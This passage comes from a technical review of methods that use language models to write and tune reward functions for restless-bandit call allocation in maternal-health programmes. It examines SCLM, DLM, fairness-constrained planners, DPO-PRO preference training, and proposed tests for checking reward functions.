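"Gain" is the change in the favoured groups' utility relative to the default policy. The paper describes it as a sum over the groups in the column heading but as an average in the text. The average fits the other results better. In the main experiment, utilitarian SCLM had a summed gain of 21.5% on the 12 two-group requests alone. If the 13.1% were also a sum and came from the same runs, the favoured groups in the six one-group requests would have lost 3.6% on average.

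The unit of the shift is less clear. The paper doesn't give the distance between bands or say whether it converts utilities to shares first. If it does, and neighbouring bands are one unit apart, 0.302 would be equivalent to moving 30% of all engaged weeks to a neighbouring band. That seems too much, since the income distributions of the three sets of real-world results in the paper are at most 0.04 apart on the same scale. The numbers can still be used to rank the methods within each set of data, but a programme can't work out from 0.099 how many calls moved.

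The researchers drew the features in the synthetic data independently, so correlations between features can't explain those shifts. The second cause, selection on the effect of a call, can probably explain them.

On the real-world data, asking the model in words to limit the shift hardly reduced it and removed the favoured groups' entire gain. The shift fell from 0.302 to 0.276, about one standard error of the difference. This isn't strong evidence that language models ignore such instructions, because the model had to compare 19 group totals for each candidate with the default totals, whereas SCLM got a computed distance. Putting those distances in the prompt would have been easy and would have made the test fairer.

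When SCLM scored reward functions on these shifts, the shifts fell by about two thirds. Some fall was almost certain, because SCLM selected functions using the earth mover's distance and the researchers evaluated the result with the same measure. They had avoided this overlap when measuring the favoured groups' gain. The result shows that the pools contained functions with much smaller shifts, but not that women outside the favoured groups would look better off on another measure, such as the largest loss in any one group.

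The higher gain is harder to explain, because SCLM already picks the candidate with the highest prioritisation score in the pool without the extra clauses. Adding another objective can't raise that score. If the scores matched the evaluation, the gain couldn't have risen from 13.1% to 15.4% with the same candidates. The rise is about 1.75 standard errors if the two averages are independent, so it could be noise.

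A mismatch between the scores and the evaluation could also produce it, and the way SCLM adds up scores makes this more likely. Verma and colleagues rescale the shift scores so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1, whereas a 10% gain for a favoured group counts as only 0.10. If the code follows the formulas, going from the largest to the smallest shift in the pool counts as much as doubling a favoured group's engagement. SCLM would then select mainly for small shifts. If this selection led to higher gains, that would suggest the prioritisation scores were a poor guide to the gains measured in the evaluation.

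### Protecting the total

The same approach works for the fall in total utility. The user adds a clause to maximise everyone's engagement, and SCLM scores each candidate by its simulated total. These are the results on the real-world data:

| Method | Gain of favoured groups | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.8% | −6.23% |
| DLM, asked in words to maximise the total | 3.4% | −5.69% |
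| SCLM | 13.1% | −5.37% |
| SCLM, total scored | 8.9% | −3.91% |
| SCLM, total and shifts scored | 11.5% | −3.85% |

Here the extra clause reduces the fall in total utility from 5.4% to 3.9% but, as expected, also reduces the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%.

The 3.9% fall is a share of all engagement, including the weeks in which women would have listened without any call, so the share of the calls' benefit that is lost is larger. To take an invented figure, if 80% of engaged weeks would have happened anyway, the fall would remove almost a fifth of the engagement that the calls add. The paper doesn't report total engagement without calls, which a programme would need to judge the loss.

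The last row is odd for the same reason as before, since adding shift clauses to the total-utility clause raised the favoured groups' gain from 8.9% to 11.5%, about 2.3 standard errors if the averages are independent. On the synthetic data, adding the total-utility clause to plain SCLM raised the gain from 9.3% to 13.2%. Several rises of this kind make a mismatch look more likely than chance alone. Verma and colleagues also say the version with all the clauses has low unintended shifts, but their results table gives no shift for it.

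The worded version told the language model that it could find the total by adding up the rewards in each feature's bands. This works for the paper's real-world results, where the bands of age, income and education give the same total for any one reward function. But in one set of synthetic results, the bands add up to 418 for feature A, 305 for feature B and 272 for feature C. Every arm should belong to one band of each feature, so the totals should match. Computing the total in code and printing one number would avoid the problem.

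### A bad candidate can change the winner

Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 creates a further problem. For each clause, the formula is

rescaled score = (score − lowest in pool) / (highest in pool − lowest in pool)

The rescaled score therefore depends on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose three candidates score (10, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 10) on two clauses that both use this formula, and a fourth candidate with scores of (0, −10) is then added. No one would choose the fourth, because (0, 10) matches it on the first clause and beats it on the second.

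| Candidate | Rescaled, pool of three | Sum | Rescaled, pool of four | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (6, 5) | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 and 0.75 | 1.35 |
| (0, 10) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (0, −10) | – | – | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Adding a fourth candidate to the pool of three changes the winner from the balanced candidate (6, 5) to (10, 0), although nobody's preferences have changed and the new candidate comes last. The new candidate doubles the range of the second clause, so each point on that clause now counts half as much.

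Language models do write candidates like this. The function from *Balancing Act* that gives every woman −1 led to a total utility of 862, compared with 959 for its rival. Suppose the other candidates in a pool had totals between 940 and 960. A difference of 10 between two of them would count as 0.5. Adding the broken function to the pool would reduce that to about 0.1, so one coding error would remove most of the effect of the clause meant to protect the total.

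Removing dominated candidates first would fix this example but not the general problem. A candidate with scores of (11, −10) isn't dominated, because it scores highest on the first clause, and adding it to the original three also makes (10, 0) win. The opposite distortion occurs when candidates are nearly alike. If every total lies between 950 and 951, the rescaling turns a difference of one into a full point.

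A programme can avoid these problems by fixing the scale before the model writes any candidates, for instance with 0 for a 10% fall in total utility and 1 for no fall. Setting a limit is even simpler. The programme could reject every candidate that lowers total utility by more than 2%, then choose among the rest by their effect on the favoured groups. Someone has to choose the 2%, but a health worker can at least discuss that number.

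### Fairness inside the planner

SCLM can only choose among finished candidate reward functions, so if all 20 take calls away from more educated women, the one it selects will too. Researchers on restless bandits have also built protections into the planner, so that these apply regardless of the reward function.

One approach guarantees each individual a minimum level of help. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) presents a policy that maximises expected reward while giving every arm at least a minimum probability of help. In a programme with 300 weekly calls for 3,000 women, the average probability is 10%, so a minimum of 5% would commit 150 calls a week and leave 150 to allocate by priority. Other planners, reviewed in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), help each arm at least once in every fixed period. In the same programme,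 a period of ten weeks would use every call and leave none to allocate by priority.

These rules guarantee that people receive help, but the help may not improve their outcomes, and some calls go to women who would have listened anyway. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* and aim instead for balanced outcomes between groups. Their planner first divides the budget among predefined groups, then uses Whittle indices to choose people within each group.

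They tried two rules for dividing the budget. The maximin rule gives each further unit of budget to the group with the lowest average outcome so far. The Nash rule maximises the product of the groups' outcomes. In their small example, b units of budget give the first group an outcome of 2b + 1 and the second group 4(b + 1), with two units to share:

| Rule | Units to each group | Outcomes | Sum |
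|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

In a simulated maternal-health programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls per round, the equitable policies reduced total reward by at most 15% and made the groups' average outcomes two to four times as equal, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all the averages are the same. The budget covered 30% of the mothers in each round, three times the share in *Balancing Act*, so the loss in reward could be different in a programme with fewer callers.

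Maximin can lose a lot of total reward when the worst-off group doesn't respond to help, because that group stays the worst off however many calls it gets and the rule keeps sending it more. Killian and colleagues saw this in a synthetic test with five groups, two of which barely responded. With 20 calls for 100 arms, maximin lost almost nothing in total reward, but with 33 calls it wasted much of the extra budget on those two groups.

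The Nash rule avoids that waste but favours small groups. Suppose a group of 10 women has 10 engaged weeks, a group of 100 has 100, and one more call adds a week to either. The call multiplies the small group's outcome by 1.1 and the large group's by 1.01, so the product of the two outcomes grows more if the small group gets the call. Killian and colleagues correct for this by resampling the smaller groups until all are the same size, dividing the budget, and scaling the shares back to match the original group sizes. The correction depends on a conjecture about how a group's outcome grows with its size, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

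The formal guarantee is also limited. The planner can't compute a group's best outcome exactly, so it uses an upper bound. Killian and colleagues sketch a proof, for identical arms, that the bound exceeds the true value by less than (N − b) × H, where N is the number of arms, b the calls per round and H the number of rounds. For 200 arms, 60 calls and 20 rounds, that allows an error of almost 2,800 when the largest possible total is 4,000, so the case for the method depends on the simulations.

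All of this assumes that the planner knows how people respond to calls. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and learns the transition probabilities and the groups' budgets together. It reports much better equity with little loss of utility on synthetic and real-world data. *Bi‐Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) also divides the budget among groups first, but it uses a contextual bandit to choose people by their features and allows for results that arrive late.

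*Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Singh, Tambe and Taneja, penalises imbalance instead of forbidding it, using data from a maternal-care programme. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the women the planner selects and everyone enrolled. One form of it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the groups, where p is a group's share of the selected women and q is its share of all the women. If the two income groups in the schooling example are the same size, half of all the women have little schooling. The even split of calls then has a divergence of 0, and sending all 20 calls to low-income mothers gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. SCLM's clause compares the calls with the default policy, but this penalty compares them with the population, so it doesn't protect an imbalance that the default policy created. The researchers describe their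 results as initial, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee calls to any group.

Fixed budgets guarantee each group a set amount of spending, but spending equally on each group can reduce the total help provided. *Learning to Be Fair* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical programme that pays for rides to court. If one group lives farther away, its rides cost more, so equal spending means fewer rides in total.

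If group budgets give each income group a fixed number of calls, a higher weight for low income in a language model's reward function has no effect, because it doesn't change the order of the women within a group. Someone would have to express the priority on income in the budgets, as a number of calls for each group. A weight on age would still affect which women in each group get calls.

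## Adjusting the weights, or the model that writes them

When a simulation shows that a reward function sends calls to the wrong women, the language model can revise the function's weights after reading the results, or a separate procedure can tune them while the rest of the code stays fixed. A programme can also train the model on better and worse functions so that its first attempts improve.

### DLM's search over powers of ten

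DLM leaves the revision to the language model. To explain why this might work, Behari and colleagues compare the model to a simple search algorithm. It first picks the relevant features, then chooses a weight for each from the set

S = {α^k : k = −K, …, K}

With α = 10 and K = 2, each weight can be 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The algorithm starts with every weight at the minimum. It multiplies the first weight by α until the simulated outcome stops improving, then moves on to the next weight. For two weights this takes about 10 trials, while testing every combination takes 25.

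V(w, w*) is the model's rating of the outcome of weights w when the true weights are w*. The proof assumes that V is monotone, meaning that if every weight in v is at least as close to its true value as the same weight in u, then V(u, w*) ≤ V(v, w*). The proposition is that, under this assumption, some transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can run the search and find the best weights in the set. In the proof, the algorithm is written in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers, and the resulting transformer needs only a few layers.

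The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on text produces one or that Gemini Pro works this way. It also takes V as given, whereas Gemini Pro had to evaluate the percentages itself. In the experiments, the model had only four trials per request. Several of its weights, such as 0.6, 4 and 17, aren't powers of ten. Asking it to reason step by step did not significantly improve the rewards.

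### Why the search can stop too early

Many different weights produce the same calls, so the value often doesn't change between trials. In the earlier population, the favoured group gets no calls below a ratio of 4 and all 20 calls above it. In this example, the weight of the rest stays at 1 and the true weight of the favoured group is 100.

| Weight tried | Distance from 100 | Calls to favoured group | Value |
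|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

These values satisfy the monotonicity assumption, because moving the weight closer to 100 never lowers the value. But the search starts at 0.1, tries 1, and stops because the value doesn't improve. It returns 0.1, and the favoured group gets no calls.

The error in the proof here is inferring that the larger weight is no closer to the true weight whenever it doesn't raise the value. Monotonicity justifies that inference only if the value falls, not if it stays the same. The printed pseudocode produces a tie even sooner, at its first step, because that step compares two identical sets of weights. It therefore returns the initial weights if followed literally.

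The assumption is also a poor fit for a search over powers of ten, because it measures distance by subtraction. If the true weight were 10 instead of 100, a weight of 100 would be 90 away and a weight of 0.1 only 9.9 away. The assumption would require 100 to do no better than 0.1, although in this population 100 gives the right calls and 0.1 gives the wrong ones.

Continuing the search through ties fixes the four-point example, but it can fail with two weights if the outcome is good only when both are roughly right. While the second weight is at its minimum, changing the first makes no difference, so the search raises the first to its maximum and never returns to it. Testing all 25 combinations avoids this and would take less than 15 minutes at the speed Verma and colleagues reported in *Balancing Act*.

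Even a complete search needs a way to tell which outcome is best and a rule for when to stop revising. DLM's second round made some good reward functions worse. *R^2E* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for reward functions, leaves the stopping rule open.

### Tuning the numbers separately

With one favoured group and a clear target, a programme can find the ratio without a language model. Suppose the favoured group should get 10 of the 20 calls in the earlier example where the effect of a call varies within each group. Raising the ratio never reduces the group's calls in that example, so the programme can search by repeatedly halving the range from 1 to 21. After trying 11 and 6 (both too high), 3.5 (too low), 4.75, 4.125 and 3.81, it reaches 3.97 on the seventh simulation, which gives the group between 9 and 10 calls. In the population with a jump at 4, the same search would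 show that no ratio produces an even split, so the programme would need fixed group budgets or a lottery.

Other researchers have used a language model to write the reward's structure and a second procedure to set the numbers. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, tested this on simulated mobile agents that collect data. In their system, ERFSL, GPT-4o writes one reward component for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions or saving energy, and a separate prompt checks each component's code. The model then chooses starting weights that give the components similar sizes and revises them after reading short summaries of the training results.

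The table shows the average number of revisions before the agents met all the requirements, over five repeats.

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components balanced | 0.4 | – | – |
| Not balanced | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight multiplied by 500 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

Recovering from a 500-fold error takes about five revisions, but each revision proposes five sets of weights, so it involves about 26 sets in all. Once someone has noticed that the energy weight is far too high, dividing it by 5 four times also removes the error. Xie and colleagues compared their system with other ways of prompting a language model, but not with a simple numerical rule like this one.

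In their most useful experiment for allocation, the researchers introduced a structural error by reversing a sign, so that the function rewarded agents for colliding. The model found the mistake when prompted to check individual components. When the researchers instead gave it the whole function and its results, it changed only the weights, even after they told it that the code contained errors. Reward functions for calls can have structural faults too. No positive weight can turn a product of two conditions into a sum, or make a function that omits engagement depend on it, so the structure needs checking before anyone tunes the weights.

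Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R**, make a similar split by evolving the structure of the reward separately from its parameters. They report that the resulting rewards outperformed human-designed ones on robotic control tasks. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* justifies separating the two jobs on the grounds that searches relying only on language models are weak at numerical optimisation. But robots and data-collecting agents usually have measurable goals, such as zero collisions, while a request to favour older women "slightly" has no measurable goal until someone supplies one.

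### Adding to the existing reward

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) studies allocation using restless bandits. It keeps the programme's original reward and has a language model write only an addition to it, called a shaping reward. After each round, the system compares the results with the previous round's, turns the comparison into written advice and revises the prompt. In a public health example, total utility fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage rose from 22.0% to 27.5%. The advice was to raise the shaping reward for patients under 25 and lower it for those over 60, whom the planner often selected without benefit.

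Xiong and Tambe report that VORTEX met coverage goals better than the baselines while keeping task performance high. However, their formula for the combined reward has a problem:

R_shaped(s, a, z) = R_base(s, a) + R_h(z)

Here a is the action and R_h is the shaping reward. R_h depends only on a person's features, so it adds the same amount whichever action the planner takes and can't change the best policy. The formula may be shorthand for a bonus that the planner earns only when it helps that person. That would fit the paper's preference goal, which concerns the share of help that each group receives.

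If each call to a favoured woman earns a bonus h, her Whittle index rises from W to W + h, because the subsidy for leaving her alone must also make up for the lost bonus. In the four-to-one population, the indices are 0.070 for the favoured group and 0.281 for the rest, so any bonus above 0.211 moves all the calls to the favoured group. With a bonus above 0.281, the planner would call even a favoured woman who gains nothing from a call before the women whom calls help most. A weight on engagement can't do this, because it would leave her index at zero.

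Keeping the original reward doesn't by itself protect total engagement, because a large enough addition outweighs it, so the protection has to come from the feedback on utility. Xiong and Tambe prove, under some assumptions, that the process reaches a Pareto-optimal trade-off, but a policy can be Pareto optimal and still give up a lot of engagement for a little more coverage.

### Training the model on preferences

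The methods so far correct one reward function at a time. Kim, Verma and colleagues instead change the model that writes the reward functions in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025). They tested the method on a different model in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers and a judgement about which is better. Here x is a request, and y1 and y2 are two reward functions written for it. Let π be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref the probability that it gave before this training. The margin

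m = β × [log(π(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x))]

is positive if training has shifted the model towards y1, and β is a constant. If judges prefer y1 with probability q, DPO minimises

−q × log σ(m) − (1 − q) × log σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when σ(m) = q. The stronger the judges' preference, the further training moves the model.

The robust version, DPO-PRO, assumes that q may be wrong. It replaces q with the value p that makes the loss as large as possible, subject to

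(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

where ρ sets how much error to allow for. If the model currently leans towards y1, the solution is p = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and if it leans towards y2, the minus becomes a plus. In both cases p has to stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose a judge prefers y1 in 7 of 10 trials (q = 0.7) and ρ is 0.1. Once the model favours y1, DPO-PRO treats the 70% preference as 55.5%, so the model learns a much weaker preference. If the judge prefers y1 in only 6 of 10 trials, DPO-PRO treats the preference as 44.5%. Because this is below half, the loss pushes the model back towards a margin of zero, which is the best margin for that pair. The same holds for every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65, so the model learns no preference from those pairs.

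When q is 0 or 1, the term q(1 − q) is zero, so DPO-PRO makes no correction. It therefore guards against inconsistent judgments but not against a mistake the judge makes every time. If a judge takes "high education" to exclude postgraduates in all ten trials, DPO-PRO learns that mistake exactly as plain DPO would.

### What the ARMMAN experiments found

Hiring people to compare reward functions is expensive, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini instead. The model wrote 20 candidate functions for each of 190 requests. The researchers simulated the resulting calls for 2,100 mothers, drew 50 pairs of functions per request, and asked the model ten times which function in each pair was better. This gave 9,500 pairs, each with a value of q. To add noise, they mixed in the opposite preference at a rate of 30%, which turns a unanimous preference into one of 70%.

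*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO-PRO with plain DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole dataset and not only in the preferences. The experiments trained Llama 3 8B with ρ = 0.1. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's allocation with the one from a reward function in the dataset. Without noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of these comparisons, DrDPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With noise, the order reversed, and DPO-PRO won 63.9%, DrDPO 54.8% and plain DPO 45.0%.

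The other paper used a smaller model, Phi-3 mini, and added a second measure, the average reward under the hidden reference functions from the DLM study. It also included DLM itself, which needs no training labels and ran on Gemini 2.0.

| Method | Hidden-target reward, no noise | Hidden-target reward, noise | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
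| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| DLM | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |

DPO-PRO earns more hidden-target reward than DPO and DrDPO at every setting, and DLM earns more than all three. Unexpectedly, added noise raises this reward for all six trained versions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that the added noise kept the models from overfitting to the labels' errors.

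After the noise, every q lies between 0.3 and 0.7. With ρ = 0.3, the best margin is zero for any q between about 0.26 and 0.74, which covers all the pairs. If the code follows the formulas, the ideal result of this training is an unchanged model. Yet this version has the highest hidden-target reward of the trained models, so the preference labels may have done more harm than good. A comparison with the model before preference training would help settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

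### Does a higher win rate mean a better allocation?

The win rates and the hidden-target rewards rank the methods differently. Without noise, DrDPO has the second-highest win rate of the six trained versions but the second-lowest reward. The table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be chance. GPT-4o mini also supplied the training preferences and then judged the comparisons, so the judge is not independent. A high win rate shows that a model has learned to produce what GPT-4o mini prefers, but GPT-4o mini may interpret a request differently from a health worker.

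Using a reward model, a network trained to score answers, doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues used one reward model both to supply the training preferences and to score the results on UltraFeedback, a general dataset unrelated to allocation. Without noise, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.008 had a win rate of 32.6% under the reward model's scoring, compared with 29.8% for plain DPO. When GPT-4o mini judged the same two models, plain DPO was slightly ahead, at 43.8% to 43.2%.

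A win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a method could win most comparisons by a few engaged weeks and lose the rest by hundreds. But requests that favour large groups contribute far more to the hidden-target average than requests that favour small ones, because the DLM reference functions assign an engaged week 2.1 points in the favoured group and 0.1 elsewhere.

The functions that the trained models wrote deserve a closer look than either score. For a request to favour midday calls and women registered through an NGO, both papers print this answer from DPO-PRO:

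s + 3 × (prefers 12:30–3 pm and registered through an NGO)

The second term isn't multiplied by s, so it adds the same amount to a woman's reward whatever the value of s. Every woman therefore has an effective weight of 1, as under the default reward, and the request has no effect on the calls. The same is true of the other answers printed in the papers, including those from plain DPO. Kim and colleagues may have simplified the code for print. If they didn't, the answers they present as broader and narrower readings of a request all lead to the same allocation.

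Even if the missing "s" is just a printing error, a narrower reading isn't necessarily safer. Plain DPO's answer to this request also covers women who prefer calls between 10:30 and 12:30. DPO-PRO leaves them out, which is a mistake if the health worker meant to include them.

### What each correction needs

DLM's revision needs a simulation of the current population for every request, and its running time grows with the number of women. A fine-tuned model answers without a simulation, and a non-profit can run a small model on its own computers, which helps to keep data private. But a ratio of 3 to 1 could move every call or none in the current population, and the model can't determine which without a simulation, so someone still has to simulate its answer before using it.

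Separate tuning also needs a simulator and a numerical target that someone is willing to justify. It will hit that target even if the reward function favours the wrong women. All the methods can run without the hidden reference function, which researchers use only for scoring. None can correct wrong estimates of a call's effect, because the simulations behind the feedback, the tuning and the training labels all rely on those estimates.

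People could replace GPT-4o mini as the judge. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback to guide an evolutionary search for reward functions. For the calling programme, the time required depends on what people judge. At one minute per pair, labelling all 9,500 pairs once would take 158 hours, and DPO-PRO would have nothing to correct if each pair had only a single yes-or-no label. Ten judgements per pair would take almost 1,600 hours. Comparing 50 pairs of simulated allocations for a single request would take less than an hour.

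## Testing a reward function before it is used

A programme can check a reward function for faults before the function affects anyone's calls. The evidence so far suggests six tests. They aren't a published protocol, so it is unknown how many faults they would catch together.

| Test | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|
| Read the code against the feature list and tabulate the effective weights | Wrong feature numbers, wrong cut-offs, negative weights, a missing engagement state, "and" coded as "or" |
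| Multiply and divide each weight by 2 and by 4, and record who gains and loses calls | Weights that have no effect, or that sit close to a jump in the allocation |
| Repeat the request in other words and simulate it on fresh samples of women | A request that the model reads in several ways, or a result that depends on a few women |
| Change the estimated effects of a call | An allocation that depends on an uncertain estimate |
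| Compare every group with the default policy | Losses among people the request did not name, or in total engagement |
| Have the people responsible review the outcome | A function that fits the wording but not the intention |

### Reading and varying the weights

Reading the code and tabulating the effective weights come first because they need no simulation. A function that uses only the five age bands and seven levels of education has 35 effective weights, which fit on one page. If the table labels features by name instead of number, a health worker can see whether the women she meant to prioritize have the highest weights.

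The table of weights also shows which reward functions are duplicates. While building a tool for health workers, Verma and colleagues noticed that functions with different code often gave a large share of the women the same reward. A set of four candidates may therefore contain fewer than four distinct choices.

Whether a ratio is too high depends on how women respond to calls, so the next test needs the planner. The following table starts from a ratio of 3 and uses the earlier population of 200 in which a call's effect varies within each group.

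| Weight ratio | Calls to favoured group, 20 calls | Calls to favoured group, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 20 | 50 |

With 20 calls, a ratio of 3 has no effect and a ratio of 6 has the full effect. With 50 calls, doubling the ratio nearly triples the favoured group's share. Someone who chose 3 without much thought should see both rows before settling on it. If none of the five ratios changes the calls, they need to test a wider range to find out whether the preference has no effect or already has its full effect.

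Multiplying every weight by the same number shouldn't change the calls, so it is a useful control. If a trained neural network produces different calls, the difference comes from training, and the programme shouldn't attribute changes of that size to the weights.

### Repeating the request

A single reward function doesn't show how much the request left to the model. In the DLM examples, requests with the word "slightly" led to ratios from 1.2 to 141. Repeating a request ten times, in several wordings and in the languages that staff use, would show whether the model keeps favouring the same women and how much its ratios vary. The variation is harmless if every ratio leads to the same calls, but if the ratios fall on both sides of a threshold where the calls change, a person has to decide which ratio to use.

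An experiment outside allocation suggests that this variation between reward functions can outweigh variation in training. Wang and colleagues used a grid-world task in which an agent must find a key and open a door. They compared different reward functions from the same model with repeated training on one function. The standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between functions and 0.3 between training runs. In a separate design that crossed functions with training runs, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance, though the interval was wide (66% to 100%). On continuous-control tasks such as moving a simulated arm, training and unexplained variation mattered more.

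The simulated women also need to change from run to run, but if the favoured group has two members in one sample and none in the next, we can learn little about the reward from the results. A larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more women from the favoured group, solves this.

### When the effect of a call is uncertain

In the four-to-one example, a call raised engagement by 0.20 in the general group and by 0.05 in the favoured group, so the calls moved between groups at a weight ratio of 4. Now suppose the 0.05 is only an estimate.

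If the favoured group's effect is plausibly between 0.02 and 0.08, the ratio needed ranges from 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5 to 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. A ratio of 5 moves the calls only if the planner's estimate is above 0.04.

The true effect doesn't change the allocation, because the planner has only an estimate of it. With an estimate of 0.05 and a ratio of 5, the planner gives the favoured group all 20 calls even if the true effect is only 0.02. The table therefore separates the estimated effect from the true effect.

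| Effect in favoured group | Ratio needed | Calls to favoured group at 5 to 1, if this is the estimate | Engaged women added next week by 20 calls to favoured group, if this is the truth | Engaged women given up elsewhere for each one gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A programme therefore needs two sets of simulations. The first reruns the planner with each plausible estimate to see whether the calls go to different women. The second keeps the calls fixed and changes how the simulated women respond, to see what those calls would achieve. In the worst case here, the programme loses ten engaged women for each one it gains, although a ratio of 5 was supposed to limit the loss to five.

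Raising the ratio to 11 would make the allocation the same across the whole range, but that wouldn't necessarily make it a good allocation, since the designer would be knowingly accepting that exchange of ten for one.

Uncertainty about the general group widens the range further. If its effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the ratio needed runs from 1.9 to 12.5. Narrowing these ranges takes a lot of data. With about half the women engaged, estimating the effect of a call on favoured women to within 0.03 either way would take a randomised comparison of roughly 2,100 who get a call and 2,100 who don't.

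A field trial at ARMMAN shows how much estimates of the transition probabilities can matter when the reward stays the same. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma and colleagues describe dividing 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group received no live calls. The other two each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, planned under the same default reward but with transition probabilities from different models. One model was trained to predict listening as accurately as possible. The other used decision-focused learning, which trains a model to make predictions that lead to good choices of whom to call.

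Compared with the group without calls, the accurate-prediction planner reduced the cumulative loss of engagement by 10% and the decision-focused planner by 31%. (The chapter also says the decision-focused planner prevented 560 more losses than the accurate-prediction planner, but 560 fits the 31% only as the difference from the group without calls.) Both planners used the same reward function, so a programme that tested only its reward code would not have found out why their results differed.

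### Showing the outcome to health workers

The comparison with the default policy should cover both calls and engagement, for every group and for combinations such as young women with low incomes, because call counts alone can mislead. In the four-to-one example, a ratio of 5 gives the favoured group all 20 calls, but only one more favoured woman is engaged the following week. In VORTEX, the system by Xiong and Tambe, this allocation would meet the preference goal, which concerns shares of help, and the loss would appear only in the separate measure of total utility.

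In PRIORITY2REWARD, the 2025 demonstration tool by Verma and colleagues, a health worker types a preference into a dashboard and Gemini Pro writes four candidate reward functions. The tool simulates each one ten times, with the same numbers of mothers, calls and weeks as *Balancing Act*. One view shows how the calls are distributed over groups, and the other shows the distribution of engagement. Both include the default reward for comparison, and the health worker can click through the charts for more detail.

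Speed matters for this kind of review, because people will try more variations if they don't have to wait. Like *Balancing Act*, the tool computes the Whittle index directly. It also stores the results and reuses them when a new function gives a woman the same reward. These two changes made it about five times as fast.

The published description doesn't mention a test with health workers, so it is unclear whether they understand the charts or catch bad reward functions with them. It also doesn't mention showing uncertainty about the effect of a call. A chart based on one set of estimates could make an allocation look settled when a slightly different estimate would reverse it. Showing the low, middle and high estimates side by side would be a simple addition.

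Reviewers would also need to look beyond the group they asked about and see which women lose calls. A health worker who typed "prioritise older mothers" will naturally look at older mothers first. The tool's default comparison shows the other changes, but someone still has to look at them and decide whether they are acceptable.

### Tests that need a measure of success

Researchers have developed other checks for model-written rewards, mostly in robotics and games. Many compare the reward with a separate measure of success, such as whether a robot has opened a cabinet. A priority between groups has no ready-made measure of this kind, so someone has to define one. Total engagement doesn't reflect the priority, and measuring engagement only in the favoured group leaves out everyone else.

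The diagnostic method of Wang and colleagues trains an agent briefly and checks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, it may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If reward and success are both below 0.1, the reward may be too weak to guide learning. The language model then receives the warning along with its old code and revises the function up to three times.

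On the key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3% with no added reward to 97.6% with this method. On a harder corridor task, it rose from 31.2% with a single model-written function to 86.7% with this method. But the single function and the revised ones came from different prompts. When the researchers gave both versions the same task description and general warnings, and tested three language models on the two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may come from telling the model about common faults at the start, which a programme could do with little effort.

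These diagnostics wouldn't detect misweighting between groups. If the request was to favour older women slightly and the function favours them 21 to 1, it still produces high reward and high engagement among older women, so neither warning appears.

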